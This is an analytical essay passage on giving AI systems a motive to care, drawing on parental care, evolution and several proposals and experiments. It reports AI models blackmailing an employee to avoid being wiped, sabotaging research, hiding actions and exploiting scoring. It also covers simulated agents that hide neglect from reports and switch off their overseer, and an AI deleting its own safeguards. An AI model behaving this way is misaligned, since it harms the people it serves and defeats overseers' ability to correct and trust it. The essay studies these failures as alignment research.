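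Pope also argues that selection could never have made people value genetic fitness. Selection needs variation to work on, and no early human valued fitness even slightly, because none had the concept. Pope quotes the researcher Alex Turner, who similarly argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so a person who never thinks about fitness can't learn to value it. People learn early what a child is, which makes a child much easier to value.

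This objection seems right, and it is directly relevant to care. Language models have read a great deal about human welfare, so developers can reward a model that already has the concept. But the breeding essay concedes that a model can understand what promotes welfare without being motivated to promote it.

Pope originally gave about 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to other sources. He later moved much more weight to results from machine learning. He points out that humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people have grown up with different rewards and experiences. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a future without them, however powerful that person becomes.

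Pope's 2023 essay criticised the use of evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow whatever kept it safe. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence, and that Pope's standard would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. The objection is fair, because a precedent with known causes can still show what to look for, though not how likely the same failure is in AI.

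The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* also accepts evolution as evidence but draws the opposite conclusion, pointing to humanity's enormous success by evolution's measure. It argues that if intelligence often made species stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of clever species that died out. But effective contraception is very recent, and birth rates in many countries have already fallen below replacement level, so it is too early to count humans as a success by that measure.

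### Parental love on both sides of the argument

The dispute becomes clearer if we ask whether a parent's motives benefit the child or spread the parent's genes. Suppose a two-year-old has an illness that will leave her unable to have children, and her mother goes on loving her and spending money on her care. If the child will never help her relatives to have children either, the mother's devotion does nothing to spread her own genes, but it helps her daughter a great deal. Similarly, parents who use contraception can have fewer children than they otherwise would, and often do more for each one.

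Parental love no longer tracks genetic fitness, but it is still directed at the child. This is encouraging evidence that concern for another's welfare can survive in surroundings very different from those where it evolved. It doesn't show that developers will get the motive they want from the criterion they train on. Selection favored genetic fitness and produced parental love, which people happen to admire. Developers who train an AI are in selection's position, and they want the AI to follow their criterion. One participant in the discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* worried that similar evolutionary pressures could produce very different values that served fitness about equally well. Some of those values might be terrible by our standards.

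A less familiar parallel is that genes can't see or plan, yet they build much more capable brains that can, and for hundreds of millions of years those brains have mostly done what spreads the genes. But this took a vast number of failures, as animals whose rewards led to the wrong behavior starved, were killed by predators or never mated. The same process couldn't be used to make an AI safe if it were more powerful than its developers, because the developers might not survive the failures.

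### Which differences help, and which hurt

The greatest advantage of training is that developers can choose what to reward. Selection favoured neglect of the sickly chick in the earlier example, but developers can reward an AI for helping most where the need is greatest. They don't have to copy the conditions under which a tamarin abandons her twins or a langur kills an infant. They can also test a model before anyone relies on it, correct a fault within days and keep what worked.

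The greatest disadvantage is that developers have to measure welfare, whereas selection acted on what happened. A cuckoo can deceive a reed warbler, but the warbler still leaves no young that year, so selection works against whatever made it gullible. An AI that deceives the people who rate it gets a higher score, and training makes the deception more likely next time. A closer copy of kinship would score an AI on how people fared weeks or years later. That would be slow, and developers often couldn't tell whether the AI had made the difference.

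Errors in AI could also do far more harm. A neglectful mother harms only her own young, but copies of a popular AI model share the same weights, so one fault can reach millions of people at once. If the model had become too powerful for anyone to retrain or replace, people could not select against the fault.

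## How could a drive to care be given to an AI?

Researchers have proposed four ways to give an AI a motive to care. Developers could reward one agent for keeping a weaker one alive and study what develops inside it. They could write something like human sympathy into the reward function. They could fix objectives in the AI's architecture, the part of its design that training doesn't change. Or they could train a language model on text that shows how a caring character acts and why.

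| Proposal | What developers supply | Nearest counterpart in nature |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the survival of a weaker agent | A simulated world with a dependent in it | Natural selection |
| Reward sympathy and approval | A reward function | The innate drives that selection produced |
| Fix objectives in the architecture | A module that scores every plan before the AI acts | Instincts |
| Train a character | Documents, stories and example answers | Upbringing and culture |

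Rewarding survival is the proposal most like evolution, because natural selection also favored whatever kept young alive, and the motive to care arose without being designed. The other proposals start from something that evolution or human culture has already produced.

### Does care need a body?

Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the biology needed for care. If he is right, none of the four proposals would work. Research on mice seems to support him, since mothers whose galanin cells can't detect pregnancy hormones look after their pups badly.

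An AI could have the function of a hormone like oxytocin without the chemistry. The hormone changes how a mother's brain responds to pups, and other things can make a similar change. Virgin rats without ovaries usually start caring for pups after about a week with them, and blue light made male mice groom pups that they would otherwise have attacked. For an AI, an engineer needs something that makes a person's distress change what the AI does next.

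This reply is good but incomplete. Those substitutes all acted on living nerve cells, so the experiments don't show whether software could play the same role. Care in the full sense may also involve feeling, and nobody knows whether an AI feels anything. But people's safety depends on which outcomes a capable AI pursues, and pursuing an outcome doesn't obviously require a body. Thagard's objection is more useful as a warning about evidence. Someone who speaks tenderly to a child usually has the feelings that go with the words, but a language model can learn the words from text, so they are weaker evidence that it cares.

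### Rewarding the survival of a weaker agent

The forum essay that described parents' "caring drive" as too complex for a list of routines also proposes an experiment. An agent first learns to look after itself in a simulated world shared with other agents. Then a "baby" agent appears beside it, slower and easier to kill, and the "mother" now earns reward only while the baby is alive. The baby gradually becomes more capable. In another version, the baby grows up and has a baby of its own, and each agent earns reward for every moment its offspring survives.

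The essay's author hopes that a varied world would make the care general. A network that has to add many different pairs of numbers does better by learning addition than by memorising the answers. Similarly, a mother who keeps meeting new dangers might do better by wanting the baby to be safe than by learning a routine for each danger. To do this, she would need a good model of her world, and the author is imagining an agent about as capable as a cat.

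Researchers would study this mother rather than deploy her. They would look for the parts of her network that produce care, then damage those parts and change her surroundings to see what she still does. They would also look for a mechanism that turns off care, like the one that lets a tamarin abandon her twins. The author expects training to create such a mechanism only if the mother can have another baby, so a mother with one baby per lifetime might never abandon it. Engineers would then rebuild the caring mechanism from scratch with people in the baby's place, leaving out any hidden motives that training had produced.

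The main objection is that the mother would find ways to raise her score that have little to do with care. Suppose a baby that wanders freely has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and a baby that its mother pins in a corner has a 0.1% chance. The wandering baby lives for 100 steps on average and the pinned baby for 1,000, so pinning the baby earns ten times the reward. Researchers could add a reward for how far the baby travels, but then the mother might drag it round in circles.

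The author also expects the score to stop being a good measure of care if training optimizes for it hard enough, and hopes that training will produce a simple, genuine form of care before it produces tricks for raising the score. That hope looks weak in a simple world, where holding a baby still is easier to learn than foreseeing what it will need. In reply to a reader, the author imagined a mother that shuts her baby in an enclosure and guards the only entrance. This could be an effective way to care for the baby, but a jailer who did the same would get the same score.

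Natural selection had this flaw too, since suffering influenced it only by affecting survival or reproduction. So the proposal's close resemblance to evolution is partly a weakness. The proposal also differs from evolution in the way Pope pointed out, because training adjusts the mother's network directly. A closer copy would try many reward functions and keep the ones whose learners raised the most babies, but this would take far more computing power.

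Timing could also be a problem. If an interesting caring drive appears only in agents nearly as capable as people, researchers could not study it until they already needed it. The author accepts that the approach would then be a dead end.

### Writing sympathy and approval into the reward

Byrnes would rather have programmers write the reward function themselves. He has in mind a future AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, by predicting the results of its actions and using rewards to learn which results to seek. He proposes that much of human kindness comes from two innate rewards.

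Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think about someone who feels good and unpleasant to think about someone who is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when someone feels good about us. Byrnes traces pride and much of our respect for social norms to our ability to imagine what people we admire would think of us when they aren't there. Approval Reward also leads to status-seeking. Byrnes would leave some other human drives, such as spite, out of an AI.

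An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible, regardless of what they wanted. Byrnes expects that a powerful one might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill us all and fill the universe with something that feels more pleasure than we can. It would care about a person's plans and refusals only insofar as they affected how the person felt, and it could change those feelings with a drug.

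Approval Reward is meant to push the other way. Suppose an AI gives each plan *s* points per unit of pleasure and *a* points per unit of approval. Letting people live as they like produces 5 units of pleasure and 2 of approval. Drugging them produces 10 units of pleasure and −3 of approval, because they hate the idea. The AI leaves people alone if

5s + 2a > 10s − 3a

which means that *a* must be larger than *s*. Byrnes argues that very strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and very weak sympathy does nothing, so some range in between should do good without crushing everything else. He admits that this argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting.

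A drive for approval could also go wrong. If the AI can change people's minds, so that the drugged population gives it 3 units of approval instead of −3, drugging them scores highest at every setting. Byrnes agrees that an AI which simply wanted admiration would brainwash us. He puts his hope in pride, which can work without an audience. People sometimes act to look good to Jesus or a cartoon character, whose opinion they can't manipulate. Such pride might still not last in an AI far more powerful than anyone around it.

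An AI that wants approval may also come to take pride in the wrong things. Suppose it wants approval from a man called Hugh, who approves of honesty but also of anyone who merely seems honest to him. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on it. Byrnes would therefore start from something the AI likes for its own sake. An AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things might come to admire people who are clear and truthful, then take pride in being like them. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way, but he calls it a crazy and convoluted way to make a truthful AI and suspects that a simpler one exists.

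To build either reward, engineers would need three ingredients:

1. The AI must have concepts for human emotions that the reward function can read. This is the symbol grounding problem again, since a learning system stores its concepts without labels. Byrnes leans towards using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, to find them.
2. The AI must use these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. Ordinary software can already detect faces and speech, which could direct its attention to people. (An AI that missed some people or took dolls for people would care about the wrong things, a difficulty in its own right.)
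3. These thoughts must trigger the reward.

The first ingredient is the hardest. An explicit model of human emotions would help, but nobody has one, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon.

Human behaviour is the main evidence for the proposal. People who feel sympathy rarely force pleasure on others, so some balance of these motives can work. But people also grow up in human bodies and cultures, among others of similar strength, and the same rewards might have a different result in an AI that develops without those conditions. Byrnes describes the design of such a reward function as an unsolved problem, and he expects that the situation he is preparing for would probably end in human extinction.

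### Coupling one agent's state to another's

Small simulations can test whether sharing another's distress leads to helping. In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man trained simulated agents to keep internal variables such as energy close to a healthy level. In some versions, an agent could observe its partner's state. In others, the partner's distress also worsened the agent's own state. The agents helped each other only when they shared distress in this way.

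An invented example shows why observing wasn't enough. Let an agent's distress be the square of its shortfall in energy, so that serious hunger counts for much more than slight hunger. One agent is short by 1 unit and its partner by 7, and the first agent has 1 unit of food. Eating it would cut the agent's own distress from 1 to 0. Giving it away would cut the partner's distress from 49 to 36, a fall of 13. If the agent feels a fraction *c* of its partner's distress, it does better to give the food away when

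13c > 1

An agent that can see its partner starving will eat the food itself if *c*, the strength of the coupling, is 0, but will share it if *c* is above about 0.08. This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with *c* in place of relatedness. The coupling also directs help to where the need is greatest, which selection often did not do.

In a simulation, programmers can connect an agent's distress directly to its partner's true state. An AI that served people would have to judge their state from what they said and did. It could then relieve its own distress by making them look content, or by paying less attention to them.

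In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for patterns resembling mirror neurons in artificial neural networks. Mirror neurons are brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Wyrick trained small networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad, in which losing energy represented distress. Some units in the trained networks responded both to the network's own distress and to the other player's. Wyrick traced separate circuits for self-preservation and for two kinds of help, one tactical and the other influenced by these shared responses.

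The shared units appeared only when the players' fates were linked and the network was the right size, since a large network can memorise each situation separately. This hints that a network may represent itself and others together because doing so uses less capacity. It is weak evidence about motives, though, because Wyrick used supervised learning, in which the network learns to copy correct answers. The network had no reward to share and could succeed without any motive to help the other player.

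### Fixing objectives in the architecture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Hinton's proposal in August 2025. He called it a simplified version of what he had advocated for years, which was to "hardwire the architecture" so that an AI could act only to complete objectives people gave it, within guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that he named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails. He compared them to animals' instincts and drives. He would add many simpler guardrails, and The Decoder quotes one example, a rule against swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

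LeCun had set out the general approach in earlier work, including LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard that promised systems both "steerable and safe". In his design, an AI perceives the state of the world, predicts what would follow from each possible plan, and gives the predicted results a cost. It carries out the plan with the lowest total:

total cost = cost for the task + cost from each guardrail

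Suppose a kitchen robot can deliver a cup of tea in 10 seconds by swinging its arm past someone's face, or in 15 seconds by going round them. If the robot gets 1 penalty point per second and the guardrail adds 100 for swinging an arm near a person, the quick route totals 110 points and the slow one 15, so the robot goes round.

This arrangement has an advantage over a reward function. A reward shapes an AI only during training, and the AI may learn goals that differ from what earned the reward. LeCun's costs apply every time the AI chooses a plan, including in situations that never came up in training.

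The difficulty is writing down the cost for empathy. *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's main paper on the design, which suggests hard-wiring drives into the cost module, including one that makes the robot feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans. A programmer can measure the distance between an arm and a face, but the robot would have to learn to recognise joy from examples. The most important term in the fixed formula would therefore have a learned meaning. A robot that searched for the lowest-cost plan could then make people grin, or send unhappy people out of the room so that they were no longer nearby.

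LeCun's two main guardrails also conflict. Submission would require the robot to let the toddler run into the road, while empathy would require it to carry her back. An engineer would have to decide in advance how much weight to give each one, and the architecture would enforce that decision even if it was unwise. Hard-wiring seems clearly the best of the four proposals for rules about arms and knives, but for care it mostly moves the problem into the part of the system that learns.

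### Training a character

One reader of the caring-drive essay suggested telling a language model that it loves all people as a parent loves their children. The reader argued that this would produce much of the behaviour at once, because the model was trained on so much text about parents. Developers would then only have to tune the result.

Character training, which AI companies now use, is an elaborate version of this idea. A language model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone, so developers train it to speak and act as one character. *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), a podcast with an Anthropic researcher, discusses how models learn to play such a character and how they can slip into rogue personas. Anthropic's character is Claude, and a document the company calls a constitution describes how Claude should act and why.

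*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested what kind of training makes a model keep the character it was trained to have. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. The paper concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so models acting as agents relied on text from earlier training, including stories about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

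Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training, then measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training are measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 3% |
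| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | About 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good behaviour had little effect on their own, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the behaviour did much more. To get them, the researchers told the model that wrote the answers to be honest, open about its uncertainty and willing to leave final decisions to people, then removed those instructions before training. (The reasons were part of the visible answer. The models had no separate private reasoning in these experiments.)

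The advice examples worked best for their size. In them a user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. The model learned from advising other people how to act when it faced a temptation itself. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

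Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters behaving well. In a separate experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. Many of the stories described a character's inner life, such as how it set boundaries or stayed calm in a hard conversation. The researchers don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked as well.

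Training that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice did best in the audits. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, though the reinforcement learning tasks were all aimed at preventing harm.

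This is the best experimental evidence for any of the four proposals, but it mostly concerns restraint. None of the three temptations tested whether the model would go out of its way for someone's welfare. Kutasov and colleagues quote an answer in which a trained model decides not to resist being wiped because the company's leaders have made a legitimate decision, and because blackmail would violate privacy and manipulate someone. Those are good reasons, but they are closer to the pride and respect for norms that Byrnes expects from Approval Reward than to concern for the man it could have blackmailed. A test of care would give the model a chance to help someone when nobody had asked it to and when something easier would please that person just as much. Companies also train models for warmth, which can occur without restraint or care, and vice versa.

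### Does the character go all the way down?

Seven months after the study by Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey, who worked at the same company, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

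The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training, found that the most obvious one generalised poorly, and showed that others did better on a limited set of tests. Lindsey described what happens across a much wider range of use. An engineer should probably rely more on Lindsey's account when deciding how far to trust a model, and more on Kutasov and colleagues' when deciding how to train one.

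Other recent work offers some support for the hopeful side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But these faults were easy to measure, unlike care. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in a commercial model.

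Corrective training can also hide a fault without removing it, like Hinton's coat of paint over rust. Owain Evans, who studies how training in one area changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, tried to repair models that had learned bad behaviour. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview with Evans, mixing in good data or correcting the models afterwards made them look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often came back in other contexts.

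Evans nevertheless suspects that most of a model's sophisticated agency works through its character, with no alien agent hidden underneath. If he is right, training a caring character could change what the system actually pursues. He makes a partial exception for models that exploit flaws in their scoring, because these may have a motive to maximise reward that never became part of the character. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent this, so a developer who trained a caring character and then rewarded the model for cheating could undo some of that training.

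Reading a model's explanations will not establish which motive is behind its behavior, and it is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers would have to look inside the model, much as the caring-drive essay proposes to do with its simulated mother. Dulac's laboratory did this with mice when it found cells that were active during care and killed them to see whether the care stopped. The equivalent test for a language model would be to find the activity associated with noticing a person's need, suppress it, and check whether the model stops helping or only stops talking about the person's feelings.

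## Would an AI keep its care as it learns and gains power?

An AI that cares about people today could lose that care in two ways. Once it can rewrite itself, it could remove the care on purpose. Later training could also wear the care away without the AI or anyone else intending it. Hinton's claim that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct applies only to the first.

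The care would also have to last as the AI became much more capable. EconoTimes reports that Hinton told the Starmus festival it was plausible that AI would outdo people at almost all intellectual tasks within ten years, and told The Telegraph that if we don't make AI really care about us, "we're toast". ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a wire story about the same event, opens by asking whether AI is like a tiger cub that will grow up and devour us. A cub's gentleness is little evidence of how the adult tiger will behave.

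### Why an agent might protect its care

The argument behind Hinton's claim is that an agent, like the mother offered the pill, judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. This argument is weaker for an agent with several goals. Suppose an AI gives weight *w* to people's welfare and weight 1 to a task of its own. With its care intact, it expects 10 units of welfare and 5 of progress on the task. Without it, people would get 0 and the task 9. The AI keeps its care if

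10w + 5 > 9

or if *w* is above 0.4. An AI that cared only slightly would remove its care while knowing exactly what would happen to people. If dropping care gained the task 40 units instead of 4, *w* would have to be above 4. So Hinton's claim holds only if the care is strong compared with everything else the AI wants, which is roughly what he asked for in Toronto when he said AI should care about us more than about itself.

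What a caregiver wants also matters, because only one that wants the recipient to be well has a reason to refuse the pill. A mother mouse may go to a crying pup partly to stop an unpleasant noise. A caregiver that wanted only its own relief would take the pill, since that would end its distress as surely as feeding the pup. An AI whose helpfulness rested on sharing people's distress might similarly choose to stop sharing it.

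The argument also doesn't cover ordinary training, which changes a network's weights without giving it a choice. And it applies equally to bad goals, so an AI that had learned a mistaken idea of people's welfare would protect that idea.

### A child network and its mother

Balogh has made the most direct attempt so far to express Hinton's proposal mathematically. He reverses the roles, arguing that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. In his simulations, a "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after other people and then leaves. He asks whether the child network keeps caring for them after the mother network is gone, in unfamiliar situations, and as the rewards for its own work grow.

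In the child's very small world, Anna and Béla, joined later by Cili and Dani, sometimes get thirsty and ask for water. The child has two steps to serve each request, and the water may be clean or poisoned. At each step the child can give someone water, replace the water, do its own task, or do a faster version of the task that earns slightly more but leaves no time for the person waiting. Its own task earns a reward *r*, and bringing clean water to the right person earns a token of thanks *R* = 3.

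Three parts of the design govern what the child does:

- A fixed vocabulary of harm grades what happens to people. Relief, or anything harmless, gets 1, a missed request gets 0.2 and poisoning gets 0. The child can't change these grades.
- A learned measure of acceptability grades each possible action by looking ahead. It reflects the worst harm that the child could still be sure of avoiding if it took that action and then chose well.
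- A veto permits only actions that the measure grades at 0.5 or more. If none qualifies, it permits only those with the highest grade. The child then picks whichever permitted action brings it the most reward.

Looking ahead matters most when someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

| Action | Grade for the immediate result | Grade looking ahead | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
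| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Do the ordinary task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The ordinary task harms nobody at first, but it uses up the step the child needed to replace the water. At the next step, every choice either poisons someone or leaves them thirsty.

During the upbringing, the mother checks what the child proposes. If a proposal is harmful, she carries out the right action herself and the child earns nothing more from that attempt. Merely correcting the child doesn't work as well, because a child that keeps the reward for its own task and also receives the thanks for her help always does better by neglecting people. The child's measure also learns to reproduce the mother's judgements, including those of actions the child didn't choose, so that they are still available after she has gone.

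### Indifference without a witness

By the theorem described earlier, relabelling harms changes nothing for a child whose reward ignores what happens to people, so something like a mother is needed. Balogh checked the theorem by reversing every label in the simulation, and the child's training came out identical.

Such a child is indifferent to people rather than hostile. In one test, a child without a measure neglected people at a rate of 0.354 per step but almost never poisoned anyone, because it almost never gave anyone water. It could see that people were thirsty, but its objective didn't depend on their thirst.

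Balogh concludes that the child needs at least one "witness", a source whose signal depends on what happens to the recipient. The token of thanks is such a witness, but it makes helping a way to get reward, and other work may eventually bring more reward.

### Why a penalty is not enough

The simplest way to protect people would be to charge the child a penalty *c* for harming them. The child then does better to ignore a request if

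r > R + c

With *R* at 3, a penalty of 10 fails once the child's own task earns a reward of more than 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. The kitchen robot in the previous section has the same weakness. If it lost more than 20 points for each second of delay, instead of 1, it would swing its arm past someone's face.

A multiplicative gate is more robust because it scales down the whole value of a harmful action, including all the reward the child expects afterwards. When the reward for the child's own task is very large, ignoring a request gains the child one extra step's reward, while its total expected reward is worth about 15.5 steps. A gate of 0.9 removes a tenth of that total, or 1.55 steps' reward, so the child does better by helping. A gate of 0.95 removes only 0.78 steps' reward, so the child does better by ignoring the request if the reward is large enough. The threshold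 is a gate of about 0.936. Even with a gate below that threshold, a single unusually large reward can make the harmful action more valuable to the child. If the ordinary reward is 1, the single reward has to exceed 36 for a gate of 0.5 and 3,391 for a gate of 0.01.

Balogh therefore uses a veto, which no reward can outweigh, because the child decides what is permissible before it compares rewards. The veto is needed only if there is no limit on what the child can gain. If its own values always lie between −M and M, any penalty above 2M is enough. Developers who were sure of such a limit could use a penalty instead, but it is hard to see how they could be sure of one for an AI that finds its own opportunities.

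### What can corrupt the measure

A veto is only as good as the measure behind it. Suppose a fraction *f* of what trains the measure comes from a source that labels everything as fine, and the rest comes from what actually happens to people. The measure then settles at

(1 − f) × true grade + f

For a missed request, whose true grade is 0.2, this reaches the threshold of 0.5 when *f* is 0.375. For poisoning, it reaches the threshold when *f* is 0.5. The bad source could be someone who means no harm but always praises the child.

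Below these levels, the measure can shift a good deal without changing what the child does. At *f* = 0.25, some grades moved by as much as 0.25, but every decision stayed the same. Above these levels, the measure failed well before the child's behaviour changed. The measure stopped protecting people after 27 updates at *f* = 0.4 and after 11 at 0.55, but it took another 129 to 535 updates before the child made a wrong choice more than once in a thousand steps, because it first had to discover which wrong choices the measure now allowed. An inspector who watched only its behaviour would have seen little cause for concern for most of that time.

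These thresholds don't translate directly into shares of a language model's training text. Balogh points to experiments in which one model picked up another's traits from lists of numbers unrelated to those traits, at least when the two models were closely related. A text can therefore weaken a model's care without containing anything unkind.

A measure that never changes keeps any faults it started with. Balogh gave one mother a rule that was too cautious in one place and had a gap in another. A child with a frozen copy of the rule kept both faults. A child that went on learning from what happened to people corrected both. A child that also learned from its own reward dropped the needless caution but exploited the gap in four runs out of five.

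Learning from people's outcomes works only if the child can't fake them. In another trial, children were given the option of hiding neglect. A child whose measure learned from reports hid neglect on virtually every step, causing 22 times the unavoidable level of harm while reported harm was zero. A child whose measure tracked people's actual condition kept harm to the unavoidable level. Balogh notes that this defence would fail if the child could fake the relief.

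### Switching off the mother

In a separate test, Balogh let the child disable its mother during the upbringing. The child does better to switch her off if

R / r < 0.8165

The thanks for helping must be worth at least about 82% of the reward for the child's own work. If the thanks is worth 3, she is safe until the reward for the child's work reaches about 3.7. When that reward was 6, every child she stopped for making harmful proposals frequently switched her off.

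The children that the mother only corrected hardly ever got rid of her, but only because she was doing their work for them. So the upbringing that taught care properly also gave the child a reason to get rid of her. The measure didn't count this as harm because it covers only people who want water, and the mother isn't one of them. This is a small example of why a caring AI need not be corrigible.

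### How the child did on its own

In the main test of the design, the mother left after the child's measure had passed an accuracy check. The child then moved from a world of two people to one of four, and Balogh raised its reward from 2 to 60 while it kept learning. In all five runs, the child caused no avoidable harm.

The later child could help strangers because its measure never used names. Earlier children, which learned about "Anna" and "Béla" by name, failed a stranger, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. The later design describes each situation by 27 roles, such as whether someone is waiting, how much time is left and whether the water is safe. A measure trained with two people worked unchanged with 128.

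Balogh then let the network's internal representation change too. He added a second world, in which people need a spoken reply and one word harms whoever hears it. The child may write the word in a private draft but mustn't say it. He trained the networks further to make harmful and harmless replies look alike internally. Under a protective rule, a network could take a training step only if it would still make every required judgement by a set margin. Otherwise it took a smaller step or none.

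The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. They completed all 270 episodes that involved speech and never said the harmful word. Without the rule, one network ended up permitting 18 harmful replies, and another forbade every action in 126 of 162 situations, which is also a failure when people are waiting for help. But the rule also restricted training, completely rejecting 72 of 120 proposed steps in one run.

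These are good results for a demonstration, but every episode ended within two actions, and the guarantee applies only to the kind of world that Balogh described in advance. When he allowed two people to ask for water at once, the old measure wrongly let the child spend one of its two remaining steps on its own work, which left time to help only one of them. A language model would face a harder version of this problem, since it would have to work out from ordinary speech who needs what. Balogh leaves open whether large models form a description that would support his guarantee.

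He also never tests a child that is more capable than its mother. A reward of 60 gives the child a stronger temptation but doesn't make it more capable. The hiding trial comes closest to testing power, and its outcome depended on a choice the designer made.

### Would the child choose to keep its care?

Balogh says he has no general result on this, and both of his main guarantees assume that nobody tampers with the veto or with the rule that protects the measure. The assumption matters a great deal because removing the veto would increase a child's earnings. In one comparison, children with a working veto earned 22.73 on average, while a child without one earned 68.67.

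Suppose the child could delete its veto. The measure grades an action by how much harm the child could still avoid afterwards if it chose well. A child without a veto could still bring people water, so the measure would grade the deletion as harmless, even though the child would then ignore everyone. The mother in Hinton's example refuses the pill because of what she predicts she would do after taking it, even though she could still choose to act differently. For an AI's care to lead it to refuse such a change, the AI would need to predict its own later choices honestly and count their results.

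In this respect, Balogh's child is more like a person with a very reliable conscience and no affection than like a devoted mother. It would still prefer to get on with its job. That may be enough to keep people safe while the child can't change the mechanism, but it gives little support to Hinton's claim that a caring system would keep its care even if it could remove it.

### Does niceness depend on the chance of being caught?

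Byrnes uses a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist to debate with himself whether the motives that make people decent would survive in an AI that nobody could catch or punish. He thinks much of that decency comes from Approval Reward, the pleasure we take in others' good opinion.

The pessimist starts with why Byrnes himself is honest. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. Suppose a lie would gain him 10 units and exposure would lose him 1,000. The expected loss exceeds the gain whenever the chance of exposure is above 1%. A much more capable AI could find lies with practically no chance of exposure, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, the desire for approval makes people of similar strength treat each other well, but it would fail between an AI and us.

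The optimist replies that Byrnes's fear of exposure is really about his picture of himself as honest and correct, not other people's reactions, and he has that picture even when nobody is looking. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public when he knows it will annoy them. The optimist also warns against relying on fear, because an AI that was merely afraid of getting caught would wait to misbehave until it had a really good plan.

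The pessimist accepts that pride can work for a while without an audience but thinks it needs occasional contact with people who might object. People's thinking and behaviour can deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and Lee never had the power that a superintelligent AI would have. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup, and not automatically.

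The optimist seems right that decency isn't just fear of exposure. But Balogh's arithmetic is a problem for pride too. If an honest AI loses 50 units of self-respect by lying, whether or not anyone finds out, it will still lie to gain 60. Power makes lies safer and increases what the AI can gain from them. Pride would have to work more like a veto, so that the AI never weighed certain actions against their rewards. Some people seem to rule out some actions this way, such as harming their own children.

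Byrnes's pessimist also describes a slower route. An AI that respected social norms but also wanted everyone to feel constant pleasure might gradually shift the norms until people accepted it. The optimist expects a far-sighted AI to notice this and disapprove. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved the underlying dilemma. If developers let an AI's values keep changing, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology, but locking the values in rules out moral growth and makes the AI brittle. Balogh's frozen measure, which kept its mother's mistakes, illustrates the risk of locking values in, while the child that learned from its own reward shows how values that can change are open to the wrong influences.

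### What parents show about power

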